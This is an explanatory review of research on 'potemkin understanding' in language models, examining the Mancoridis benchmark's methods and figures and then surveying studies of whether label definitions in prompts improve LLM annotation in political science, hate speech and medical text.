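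Mancoridis and colleagues start from the fact that people judge language models by exams written for people. A student who passes a well-designed exam in game theory almost certainly understands Nash equilibria, because examiners choose questions that expose the mistakes students make. The same exam is a sound test of a model only if models make the same kinds of mistakes. If they don't, a model can pass without understanding. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that, according to legend, a Russian minister put up to impress Catherine the Great.

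### Interpretations, keystones and potemkins

Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to texts that are valid under that interpretation and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations a person might hold, and every member other than f\* is a way people can misunderstand the concept.

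Take the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a four-line verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Suppose, to keep things simple, that people only ever confuse it with rhyming couplets (AABB) or with a verse whose outer and inner lines rhyme (ABBA). F_h then has three members, which give these values to three verses:

| The lines end in | Correct | Confused with AABB | Confused with ABBA |
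|---|---|---|---|
| day, light, say, night | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| day, say, light, night | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| day, light, night, say | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A keystone is a smallest set of texts that rules out every human misunderstanding, so anyone in F_h who judges all of them correctly must hold the correct interpretation, f\*. Here the top verse is a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct interpretation accepts it. The other two verses together form another. A correct definition of ABAB is also a keystone, and Mancoridis and colleagues use definitions as keystones in their main experiment.

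The keystone works only because F_h is small. Someone who accepted the top verse but rejected every ABAB verse about the sea would pass the test and still be wrong. No person thinks like that, but a model might. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on a keystone and differs from it elsewhere, and each text on which it differs is a "potemkin". Keystones are therefore valid tests for models if the set of interpretations that models can have, F_l, equals F_h. (It would be enough for F_l to contain nothing that is missing from F_h.)

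In the leading example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. When it was then asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

The formal definition treats an interpretation as a function that gives each text a single value. No such function describes GPT-4o's behaviour here, because it offered a verse as valid and then rejected its rhyme. The experiments therefore need to distinguish a model with a consistent but wrong interpretation from one with no stable interpretation.

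### The benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases.

Each model first defined each concept. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. Wherever a model's definition was correct, they looked at how it did on three tasks:

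- Classifying: the model decides whether an example is a true instance of the concept. Each literary and game-theory concept came with five true and five false examples.
- Generating: the model writes an example under constraints, for instance one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
- Editing: the model changes an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

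The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers about concepts that the model defined correctly. Because a model that guesses gets half the classification questions right, the researchers doubled that rate, so that 1 means guessing:

potemkin rate for classifying = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The overall rate of 0.55 thus corresponds to an accuracy of 72.5%, or 27.5% wrong answers. They also doubled the results of two further tests, but not those for generating and editing:

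| Test | Published rate | Share of answers wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |
| Incoherence (judging one's own examples) | 0.22 | 11% |
| Automated lower bound | 0.62 | 31% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. That criticism is fair for classifying, but the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which had not been doubled, and so reports 20% where the correct figure is 40%.

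The totals combine subjects with very different error rates. In classification, models got 9% to 27% of answers wrong in game theory, 20% to 33% in literary techniques and 31% to 41% in psychological biases, depending on the model. In generation, the biases were the easiest subject, although each answer had to illustrate two biases and avoid a third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes on them, and no model got more than 27% wrong. Game theory was the hardest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time.

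Those failures rest on very few answers, since each model wrote only one example per concept. The constraints may also have caused some of the failures. A model that knows what Pareto optimality is can still make a mistake when it has to build a game with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. One constraint for symmetric games requires that no payoff appear twice, whichever player receives it. Taken literally, this rules out every symmetric game, because both players must get the same payoff when they choose the same action. The editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edited examples.

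### Models judging their own examples

To test whether models interpret concepts consistently, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They used the seven models from the benchmark and two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an instance of the concept. They call the rate of disagreement, again doubled, the incoherence score. It was 0.22 overall and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which means that o3-mini contradicted itself on 1% to 2% of the texts it had written and GPT-4o on 32%.

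Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. That is plausible for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but inconsistency explains little of the classification errors. This table covers the seven models that took both tests, with the doubling removed:

| Model | Contradicted itself | Classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 24.5% |
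| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 23.5% |

The two models that contradicted themselves most were among the better classifiers. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself but still got nearly a quarter of the classification questions wrong. Perhaps models write easy, typical examples and then have no trouble recognising them. Or DeepSeek-R1 may consistently apply an interpretation that differs from the benchmark answers, in which case either the interpretation or the benchmark could be wrong.

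The automated lower bound uses the same idea without human labels. After a model answers an exam question correctly, it writes and answers five more questions about the same concept. It also writes a second version of each answer that contains a subtle error, then grades both versions. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. In one case, Claude correctly concluded that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not endorse its own answer.

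The overall rate of 0.62 means that 31% of the grades were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model that misunderstands a concept may also approve its own wrong answers, and the test misses those cases. This assumes that every unexpected grade reveals a misunderstanding, but an arithmetic slip would also produce an unexpected grade, and so would a "subtle error" that turned out to be harmless. The figure is better read as a lower bound on mistakes of all kinds. The rates for individual models also fit poorly with the other results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the second-highest incoherence score, had the lowest rate (0.36), while the very consistent o3-mini had 0.66.

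### Would a person who knows the definition make these mistakes?

The claim that these failures are unlike human ones depends on the premise that a person who can define a concept can use it. Mancoridis and colleagues say they "have faith" in this for haikus. The LessWrong post calls the premise obviously wrong, since students memorise definitions to pass exams, and other people can give good examples of concepts they can't define.

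The researchers anticipated part of this objection, accepting that a student who recites the quadratic formula may not understand it until they have applied it a few times. So they ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. This only modestly improved its chances of getting ten further examples right, so for these models a few correct uses were not much better evidence than a correct definition.

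*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), which compares models as speakers and as judges of language, notes that psycholinguists treat producing and understanding language as related but distinct abilities, and that people tend to be better at understanding. A person who struggles to write a poem in a given metre may easily spot that a poem breaks it. This makes GPT-4o's failure to find a rhyme that it could judge look a little less strange, although "soft" is still an odd rhyme for "out" from anyone who knows the rule.

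The premise that human misunderstandings are orderly is more plausible. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly simulates a student who applies one flawed algebraic rule consistently and solves other problems correctly. That consistency was designed into the simulation, so it doesn't show how often real students are so consistent.

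Both premises would matter less if the researchers had given people the same test. They checked only informally whether the tasks were too hard, and illustrated the point with selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The LessWrong post's guess that people would do better than the models is probably right about rhymes and haikus. But many people who know the definitions might get the subtler literary and game-theory questions wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim that no human who can give the definition would fail this way, citing the 2025 results, which contain no human scores.

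### Contestable answers about psychological biases

The lack of a human baseline matters most for the biases. The researchers took 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a particular bias, and the majority judgment became the benchmark answer.

In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend guards her phone and says little about herself. The psychologists had to decide whether he shows naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people act from selfish motives or hidden agendas while seeing oneself as objective. He calls her behaviour "sus", which suggests that he does, but he also fears that he isn't good enough for her, which doesn't sound like cynicism about other people's motives. Two careful readers could disagree about this post even if both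 understood the bias.

The psychologists' survey also printed a definition of the bias next to each post. The models apparently had no definition, since the classification prompt that Mancoridis and colleagues quote gives only the concept's name. A model whose prior concept of naive cynicism is a little broader or narrower than the survey's definition would lose marks for that alone. The same models rarely made mistakes when writing examples of the biases, so they evidently knew what a clear case looks like. Much of the 31% to 41% error rate may therefore come from unclear posts and unstated definitions.

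The gap remains when the biases are left out. The game-theory answers are much less open to dispute, and six of the seven models still misclassified at least 18% of those examples. The seventh, DeepSeek-R1, misclassified 9%.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have run the 32-concept benchmark on the leading models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agree with their own earlier outputs. The questions covered 491 concepts, from Bayes' rule to heart attacks. As before, a model wrote an example of a concept and later judged it, but this time it was told to avoid textbook cases when writing the example.

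Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for examples and 0.67 for non-examples. Subtracting these from 1 gives incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33 on the 2025 scale, which average 0.22, the same as the earlier figure. The match is largely a coincidence, because the concepts and most of the models are different. GPT-5 was nearly consistent, at 0.96 and 0.91. Mistral Large lowered the average with a score of −0.44 on non-examples, so it contradicted itself on 72% of them. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, had near-perfect agreement on several of the new tests of examples and attributes, so its earlier score probably depended heavily on the particular concepts or prompts.

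Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. This pattern held only between models, not between the concepts within one model, so it rests on ten models. Still, a model can make the same mistake when it writes and when it checks, so its agreement with itself is a poor substitute for a correct answer.

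Another experiment casts doubt on whether models reliably know the definitions themselves. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, asked newer models whether definitions from an international standard were correct. Each of 4,618 definitions appeared once as written and once with a phrase removed or some words replaced. The share of genuine definitions that models accepted ranged from 16.3% (GPT-5.2 without reasoning) to 74.6% (Claude Opus 4.6). Most models rejected about 90% or more of the altered definitions, but Opus 4.6 rejected only 63.0%. Averaging the two rates for each model gives accuracies of 56% to 69%, where guessing would score 50%.

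Models' ability to write definitions would look less impressive if they couldn't recognise correct ones, but the experiment by Ejaz and colleagues is better evidence that models differ in how strictly they read definitions than that they don't know what the terms mean. The prompt that the researchers print has a slot for the definition and none for the term. One of the definitions describes a variable that sets a neural network's structure and training, and without the word "hyperparameter" there is no clear answer to whether it is correct. Some of the altered definitions are also barely wrong, such as a definition of "conversational" that no longer says that the interaction is between the user and the system. When the researchers read 50 of the genuine definitions that GPT-5.2 had rejected with reasoning switched on, they found its criticism accurate but too strict in 62% of them.

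### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reply to the idea that potemkin understanding is an illusion. They point out that there was something behind GPT-4o's apparent understanding, since it could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise its own mistake. They propose that a language model contains many mechanisms that work in parallel and vary in reliability, and that it may use separate mechanisms to explain a rule and to follow it.

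Researchers who looked inside Claude as it added 36 and 59 found that one pathway estimates the sum as near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry, and then add the tens. That is a correct way to add, but it isn't the method Claude used.

On this view, a wrong answer has several possible causes. The model may lack a sound mechanism for the task. It may have one that doesn't activate, works from a distorted version of the case, or is outweighed by less reliable mechanisms. It may also have too little computation available before it must answer. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment on balancing parentheses in which Rai and colleagues raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening its reliable mechanisms. A model can therefore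 fail almost every time at a task it has the means to do, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened with GPT-4o's poem. Queloz and Beckmann accept that behaviour alone can't settle which cause was at work.

### When a definition in the prompt should help

In the 2025 benchmark, 211 of the 224 definitions were correct. For those concepts, the model could already write the definition itself, so putting one in the prompt should add little unless it leads the model to use a different meaning of the word or to consult a meaning that it knows but wasn't using.

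"Clone" is a likely example of the first exception. A model might list all four clone types correctly and still fail to identify which one the user means. Naive cynicism is another likely example if the psychologists' definition differs from the model's.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave small open models short stories and asked what a character knows or believes, and then what the character will do. Llama 3.1 8B identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time, much worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Adding a reminder of the mental state to the prompt raised accuracy on behaviour, but only to 63.2%. New knowledge is a poor explanation for this gain, because the model could already identify the mental state almost perfectly.

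The benefit also depends on the task. When Saxena and colleagues gave Llama demonstrations from related questions instead of a reminder, its accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

A definition should help more when the model can't state the concept correctly. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) found the reverse of the potemkin gap. The models inferred an artificial concept from demonstrations, and their predictions about new cases were more accurate than the rules they wrote down, which tended to include irrelevant attributes. Accuracy was substantially higher when the models were given the correct rule.

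A definition in the prompt shouldn't help a model that uses the right concept but misreads the case, for example by misreading a Python function or miscounting the syllables in a haiku.

Mancoridis and colleagues do not report testing their 32 concepts with definitions in the prompt, but their materials would suit such a test. Each model could classify the examples with only the concept's name, then with its own definition added, and then with the definition the psychologists saw. If its own definition improved the answers, the model had probably not been using it. If only the psychologists' definition helped, the model had probably been using a different one. If neither made any difference, the most likely causes would be misread examples and doubtful labels.

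## How much a definition in the prompt improves results

Moumoula and colleagues improved results on code clones by asking a different question, without defining a clone. Researchers in other fields, especially political science, have tested definitions more directly. They keep the category names in the prompt and vary the text that explains them. Their results range from large gains to clear losses.

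### What people add when they add a definition

People use "adding a definition" for at least four different changes to a prompt. Suppose the task is to pick out news reports about protests:

- A one-sentence meaning: "A protest is a public act by people who object to what someone in power has done."
- Inclusion and exclusion rules: a hunger strike counts, and a threat to begin one does not.
- Worked examples: "Students marched against the new fees" is a protest.
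- A rewording that replaces the task name: "Does the report describe people acting in public against someone in power?"

A one-sentence definition identifies a concept but leaves many borderline cases unsettled, and rules settle some of them one by one. Worked examples also show what an answer should look like. Of these changes, only rewording removes the associations of the concept's name.

Most codebooks give each category a meaning, rules and examples. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses "definition" for a category's whole entry, including clarifications and examples, so a gain from the entry may not come from the sentence that gives the meaning.

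Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, found a case where definitions probably didn't help. They gave Mistral 7B reports of political violence in Pakistan to sort into 12 categories, such as assassination, riot and violent political demonstration. With the full codebook the model had a weighted F1 of 0.53, and the score fell as they removed parts of the codebook. But once only the names and definitions were left, removing the definitions raised the score. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, the same model went from 0.449 with names only to 0.548 with full entries on the Pakistani reports, and from 0.665 to 0.658 on reports of American protests. So on the Pakistani reports the full entries helped but the definitions alone did not, which suggests that most of the gain came from the clarifications and examples.

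The format of a codebook also affects results. When Halterman and Keith rewrote the codebook for the American protests in a uniform format, keeping the same categories, Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.65. That gain is larger than most of the gains from definitions in the comparisons below.

Before these codebook tests, Yin and colleagues studied which parts of a task definition matter in *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) by deleting parts of the definitions they gave to models trained to follow instructions. Performance dropped substantially only when they removed the description of the output, especially the information about the labels. They could delete 60% of the text without making the results worse.

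Sometimes there is no official definition to add. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate published political science classifications, most of which came without their codebooks. The researchers had to reconstruct each codebook from the article, using GPT-5.5 to help with drafting. A definition reconstructed this way is an interpretation of the article, and the original annotators may have used a different definition.

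### Political events in fifteen categories

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, added the parts of a codebook in two steps. Their task was political event coding, which turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. Each item is a short text with two marked actors, a source and a target, and the model must choose which of 15 categories describes what the source did to the target. The categories come from the PLOVER scheme and include AGREE, AID, REQUEST, THREATEN, PROTEST and YIELD.

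The names alone don't show where the categories end. An Algerian human rights activist, Salaheddine Sidhoum, staged a hunger strike in prison against abuses by the security forces, an event that belongs under PROTEST. If he had only announced that he would begin a hunger strike, the category would be THREATEN. If he had ended the strike after negotiations, it would be YIELD, which counts as cooperation. The completed strike comes from a news report, and the researchers made up the other two versions. A reader who knew the ordinary meaning of all 15 names might well choose PROTEST each time.

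The researchers compared three prompts:

- Names only: the text, the two actors and the list of category names.
- Short definitions: each category also has a brief description.
- Rules and examples: the prompt also contains sample phrases, guidance on announced or halted actions, and rules for categories that are easy to confuse. Under these rules, a promise of aid is AGREE and a delivery is AID, while peacekeepers sent to help count as AID, not MOBILIZE.

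They ran all three on 1,033 texts with four open models from 2024 or earlier: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the macro-F1, averaged over the four models. The models always chose among the 15 categories, and the researchers then sorted the answers into four groups (verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict) and into two (cooperation and conflict).

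| Prompt | 15 categories | 4 groups | 2 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.457 | 0.597 | 0.893 |
| Short definitions | 0.574 | 0.782 | 0.906 |
| Rules and examples | 0.633 | 0.808 | 0.914 |

Even these small models could usually tell friendly acts from hostile ones without definitions. They had much more trouble with the 15 finer categories, where the codebook helped a lot. Short definitions added 0.075 to 0.146 across the four models, and the rules and examples added another 0.031 to 0.082, though this second gain is barely distinguishable from zero for Qwen2.5.

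The gain at the first step may not come from the definitions alone, because that prompt also assigned every category to one of the four groups and included a rule to prefer material conflict over verbal conflict when both seem to fit. The score for the four groups rose by about 0.185 at this step, more than the score for the 15 categories did, while the score for cooperation against conflict hardly moved. So most of the improvement on the four groups came from separating words from deeds, which the groupings and the priority rule directly address. He and colleagues present each prompt as a whole and make no claim about what each part contributes.

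Demonstrations were a poor substitute for definitions: a prompt with one labelled example per category and a one-line reason, but no full definitions, scored 0.490. The effect of step-by-step reasoning is unclear. Adding it to the fullest codebook lowered macro-F1 on the whole test set to 0.477, but gave the highest accuracy of any prompt, 0.642, on the 312 texts that the researchers used for further tests.

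The best score on the 15 categories, 0.824, came from a system that does not rely on a language model to apply the rules. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2024, turned the codebook's descriptions into sentences such as "the source threatened the target". They used a model to score how well each sentence follows from the report, then resolved the remaining cases with a hand-written decision tree. For a report that Indonesian students said they would stage mass demonstrations, the tree treats the protest as a future event and labels it THREATEN. Hu and colleagues may have fitted the system closely to their own benchmark, but the 0.19 gap suggests that the small models often failed to apply a useful rule in the prompt.

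### Reordered entries, placeholders and swapped names

He and colleagues also changed the codebook in ways that should not affect a coder who follows the definitions. They ran these tests on the 312 texts and averaged the results over the four models.

The order test listed the same entries in reverse. With the fullest codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed, but accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625 because about as many answers became right as became wrong. A political scientist using such answers as data would get about the same overall accuracy from either version but a different category for about one event in five. With short definitions, 25.5% of the answers changed, and with demonstrations alone, reversing just the list of permitted names changed 35.4%. Definitions seem to have made the answers somewhat more stable, but not stable enough.

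For the placeholder test, the researchers replaced the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on, and kept the definitions. With definitions in the prompt, the models scored a weighted F1 of 0.52 to 0.63, not far below their accuracy of 0.61 to 0.64 with the real names, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. This result is the experiment's best evidence that the models used the definitions, because the placeholders carry no meaning.

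Demonstrations alone scored 0.15 with placeholders, but that figure probably understates how much they help. On a second collection of texts, with only two categories, cooperation and conflict, the same kind of prompt scored 0.03. Guessing would score about 0.5, so a lack of information alone can't explain the result. The models may have kept answering with the original names or matched the placeholders to the wrong categories, and the same may have happened with the 15 categories.

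The swap test attached each definition to a different name. For example, the definition of a protest appeared under MOBILIZE, so a model that followed the codebook would answer MOBILIZE for the hunger strike. The scores were very low, from 0.06 to 0.19. In one case, the codebook had the definition of a threat under AID, but the model still answered THREATEN for North Korea's threat to shell a Christmas tree.

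The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because they renamed only the entries. The general instruction still contained lines such as "'protest to request' = PROTEST", some definitions still used other categories' old names, and the sample answers were unchanged. A model that answered PROTEST may have ignored the new definition or followed the general instruction. The placeholder prompts had a milder form of the same flaw. That may be why the fullest codebook, with the most rules that refer to categories by name, did slightly worse with placeholders than the short definitions (0.52 against 0.57).

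### Definitions that make results worse

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues compared prompts with and without expert-written definitions on four tasks. In everyday inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other three, it sorts posts by the aspect of well-being they concern, separates hate speech from merely offensive and normal text, and checks claims against evidence. The table shows the MCC without a definition, then with one.

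| Model | Everyday inference | Well-being | Hate speech | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.32 |
| Llama 3 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Phi-3 | 0.48 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

Every model got worse at everyday inference when the prompt defined the answer labels. "Entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" are standard terms for this task, so the models probably already understood them well. The definition also required that the conclusion necessarily follow, whereas the people who labelled the data were reading ordinary sentences and may have accepted conclusions that were only very likely.

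The gains on hate speech are consistent across the models but small, and Mistral 7B's score of 0.12 is still close to useless. Mohammadi and colleagues report larger gains in specialised fields, such as 110% for Mistral 7B on well-being. That gain came from definitions the model wrote for each post, based on the most similar labelled examples, which raised its MCC from 0.20 to 0.42. The expert definition left it at 0.20. The model's own definitions also pass on information from the labelled examples, so the gain is closer to the effect of demonstrations.

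Hate speech is a harder test of definitions than inference because the term has no agreed meaning. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and chatbots. They broke these into 14 elements, such as the target of the attack, and recombined the elements into new definitions. Then they tested three small open models on 3,901 texts from each of three collections: HateCheck (artificial test cases), Learning from the Worst (texts people wrote to be difficult for classifiers) and Measuring Hate Speech (texts from social media).

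One prompt had no definition, and another had the definition that belongs to the collection. If any definition should help, it is that one, since the labels are meant to follow it. These are the macro-F1 scores for the two prompts:

| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.56 → 0.54 | 0.79 → 0.77 |
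| Flan-T5-XL | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

Mistral 7B did worse with the official definition on all three collections, and Llama 3 did worse on two. Mistral did better with some of the recombined definitions. Its score rose to 0.82 on HateCheck and 0.62 on Learning from the Worst with a definition that listed characteristics such as race and religion, described the possible harm and included implicit hate. But the researchers tried 18 definitions on the same texts, and the best of 18 will usually score higher on those texts than on new texts.

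Flan-T5, the oldest model, gained from the official definition every time. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 saw HateCheck during training, and Flan-T5 is the only one of the three models they are sure had not seen any of these datasets. A definition would have helped the other two less if they had. Wording alone also affected scores. For Measuring Hate Speech, the official definition and one of the recombined ones contain the same elements, yet Llama 3 scored 0.74 with the first and 0.71 with the second.

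### Rules that trade one mistake for another

Melis and colleagues also examined the effects of single rules, including one stating that an attack on someone's personality, ideas or opinions is not hate speech, even if it is offensive. With this rule in the prompt, Mistral 7B's errors on harmless but misleading texts fell from 35% to 23%, but its errors on hate speech in disguised spelling rose from 21% to 29%. (The paper gives the same 29% for another group of hateful texts, so one of the figures may be a copying error, but errors rose in both groups.) The rule apparently made the model more reluctant to call texts hateful even where the exception didn't apply.

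As with the clone prompts, much of what a whole definition changed was how readily a model applied the label, and the direction depended on the model. With any definition in the prompt, Llama 3 missed less hate speech but raised more false alarms, while Mistral 7B raised fewer false alarms.

Larger models have this weakness too. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, and Llama 3.3 70B to find psychological concepts in personal writing. Gratitude was easier to identify than positive meaning making, in which a person reports a benefit from a bad experience, or negative core beliefs, which are sweeping negative judgments about oneself, others or the world.

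The researchers wrote several versions of the definition, the task description and the background, along with up to 15 rules. They combined these at random into 50 prompts per concept, chose the best and worst prompts using one set of texts, and scored those prompts on another set. Every prompt contained a definition, so the differences in score show the effect of wording and rules. For negative core beliefs, GPT-5.4's F1 was 0.55 with the worst prompt and 0.83 with the best. The gap was smaller for gratitude (0.77 to 0.87) and meaning making (0.81 to 0.87). Even with a definition, a poor prompt could leave a strong model far from the experts' judgments.

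Only three of the 71 prompt components that the researchers examined for the three concepts raised both precision and recall, and by just 0.01. One rule states that negative remarks about particular individuals, or about "some people", do not imply a negative core belief. Prompts that included it had, on average, 0.11 higher precision but 0.13 lower recall. The best prompts balanced strict and lenient rules well, and people could find them only by testing combinations of rules on labelled texts.

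Carefully chosen demonstrations largely made up for poor wording. They raised GPT-5.4's F1 for negative core beliefs from 0.55 to 0.81 with the worst prompt, but only from 0.83 to 0.86 with the best. The concept's name also affected results. Before writing the prompts, Anglin and colleagues tried replacing "negative core beliefs" with "negative assumptions" or "general negative beliefs". Both did worse, although the researchers had feared that the original technical term might be rare in the model's training data.

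Some disagreements could not be resolved by any definition. The gratitude dataset defines gratitude as "a feeling of thankfulness and appreciation", but its annotators also marked posts that simply wished someone a happy birthday. GPT-5.4 did not, and the benchmark counts this as an error. In other cases, the coders followed unwritten rules, such as not counting a negative belief that the writer had since given up. The researchers noticed this in the labelled texts and added it as a possible rule.

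### Guidelines for marking up medical and news texts

Definitions should matter most in tasks full of arbitrary conventions, such as entity extraction. A model might have to mark every mention of a disease in a text, and its answer is right only if the marked words match the benchmark exactly. Nobody can tell from the word "disease" whether "breast and ovarian cancer" is one mention or two, so projects write long guidelines for their annotators.

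Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, put annotation guidelines into prompts for models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. The guidelines improved the results on three collections of medical abstracts. The researchers then had a model find the most common kind of error on ten abstracts, explain it and add a rule to the guidelines. One new rule says to mark each condition separately in lists of symptoms such as "patients with anaemia, lymphadenopathy and rash". These additions also helped, although the researchers saw much room for improvement. They left out smaller models after a pilot in which those models followed the revised guidelines erratically and did not consistently gain from them.

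A model can apply the same guidelines differently from people. *Universal NER v2* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini on news and encyclopedia sentences in several languages, using the instructions given to the human annotators. On one group of parallel texts, the models marked 30% to 90% more names than people did. In English, people marked 682 and GPT marked 1,262. Many of the extra ones were probably generic references to organisations, which are not names. The researchers chose not to refine the prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap.

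Some evidence suggests that guidelines written for people are not the best ones for models. According to *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models annotated better with codebooks that other models had revised, with expert advice on selected points, than with a codebook that experts had refined for months. The gain must have come from conveying the concept better to a model, or from rules for cases the experts had not thought to spell out, rather than from the experts having a clearer concept.

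### Do definitions help most when the name leaves the boundary open?

The usual explanation for these differences is that a definition helps when a category's name leaves unclear which cases belong to it. He and colleagues cite Ruckdeschel's *Just Read the Codebook!* (2025), among other work, for the view that guidance is most useful when category names are specialised or hard to interpret. Their own results fit this view well. Definitions added 0.02 for "cooperation" and "conflict", which are nearly self-explanatory, while the codebook added 0.18 for the 15 finer categories, whose names are less clear.

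Limited room for improvement is unlikely to explain the small gain on two categories. The models already scored 0.893 on the first collection of texts, but on the second they scored only 0.757 at telling cooperation from conflict with names alone, and even the fullest codebook raised that only to 0.794. The decision-tree system reached 0.880 on the second collection, so the models still had plenty of room to improve.

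Hate speech is the main difficulty for this explanation. The term's boundary is as open as any, but the official definitions made Llama 3 and Mistral 7B worse in five of six comparisons. Those models may have already learned something close to the benchmark's labelling from their training data. In that case, the boundary was open for a human reader but not for them, and the effect of a definition would depend on whether the name leaves the boundary open for the particular model. That is hard to know in advance and can vary between models.

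An unclear boundary between categories does not guarantee that a definition will help, either. Few readers could say offhand how a rally differs from a demonstration, so the codebook's definitions ought to help classify reports of American protests. But Halterman and Keith found that Mistral 7B chose RALLY for a report whose first sentence contained that word, although the event clearly fitted the definition of DEMONSTRATION. The model also chose a welfare category for a sentence about school funding, even though the codebook says the category excludes education. In both cases the model relied on familiar words instead of the definitions.

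A narrower version of this explanation fits the evidence better. Definitions helped a lot when the labels followed conventions that a model could not guess from their names, such as counting an announced hunger strike as a threat, and when the model could apply those conventions once it had them. They added little when the model could already get most of the benchmark answers from the names. They made results worse when they set different boundaries for a label than the annotators used, or when they made a model that was already too strict or too lenient even more so.

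## Whether models follow a definition that conflicts with the label's name

A model's score may rise after someone adds a definition even if the model doesn't use the definition to decide its answers. Suppose a news report from Pakistan describes the murder of a mosque's imam by unknown attackers. A codebook defines the category ASSASSINATION as an attempt by someone outside the state to kill a specific person, and gives a similar killing as an example. The name, the definition and the example all lead to the same answer, so a model can get it right by reading only the name or by copying the example.

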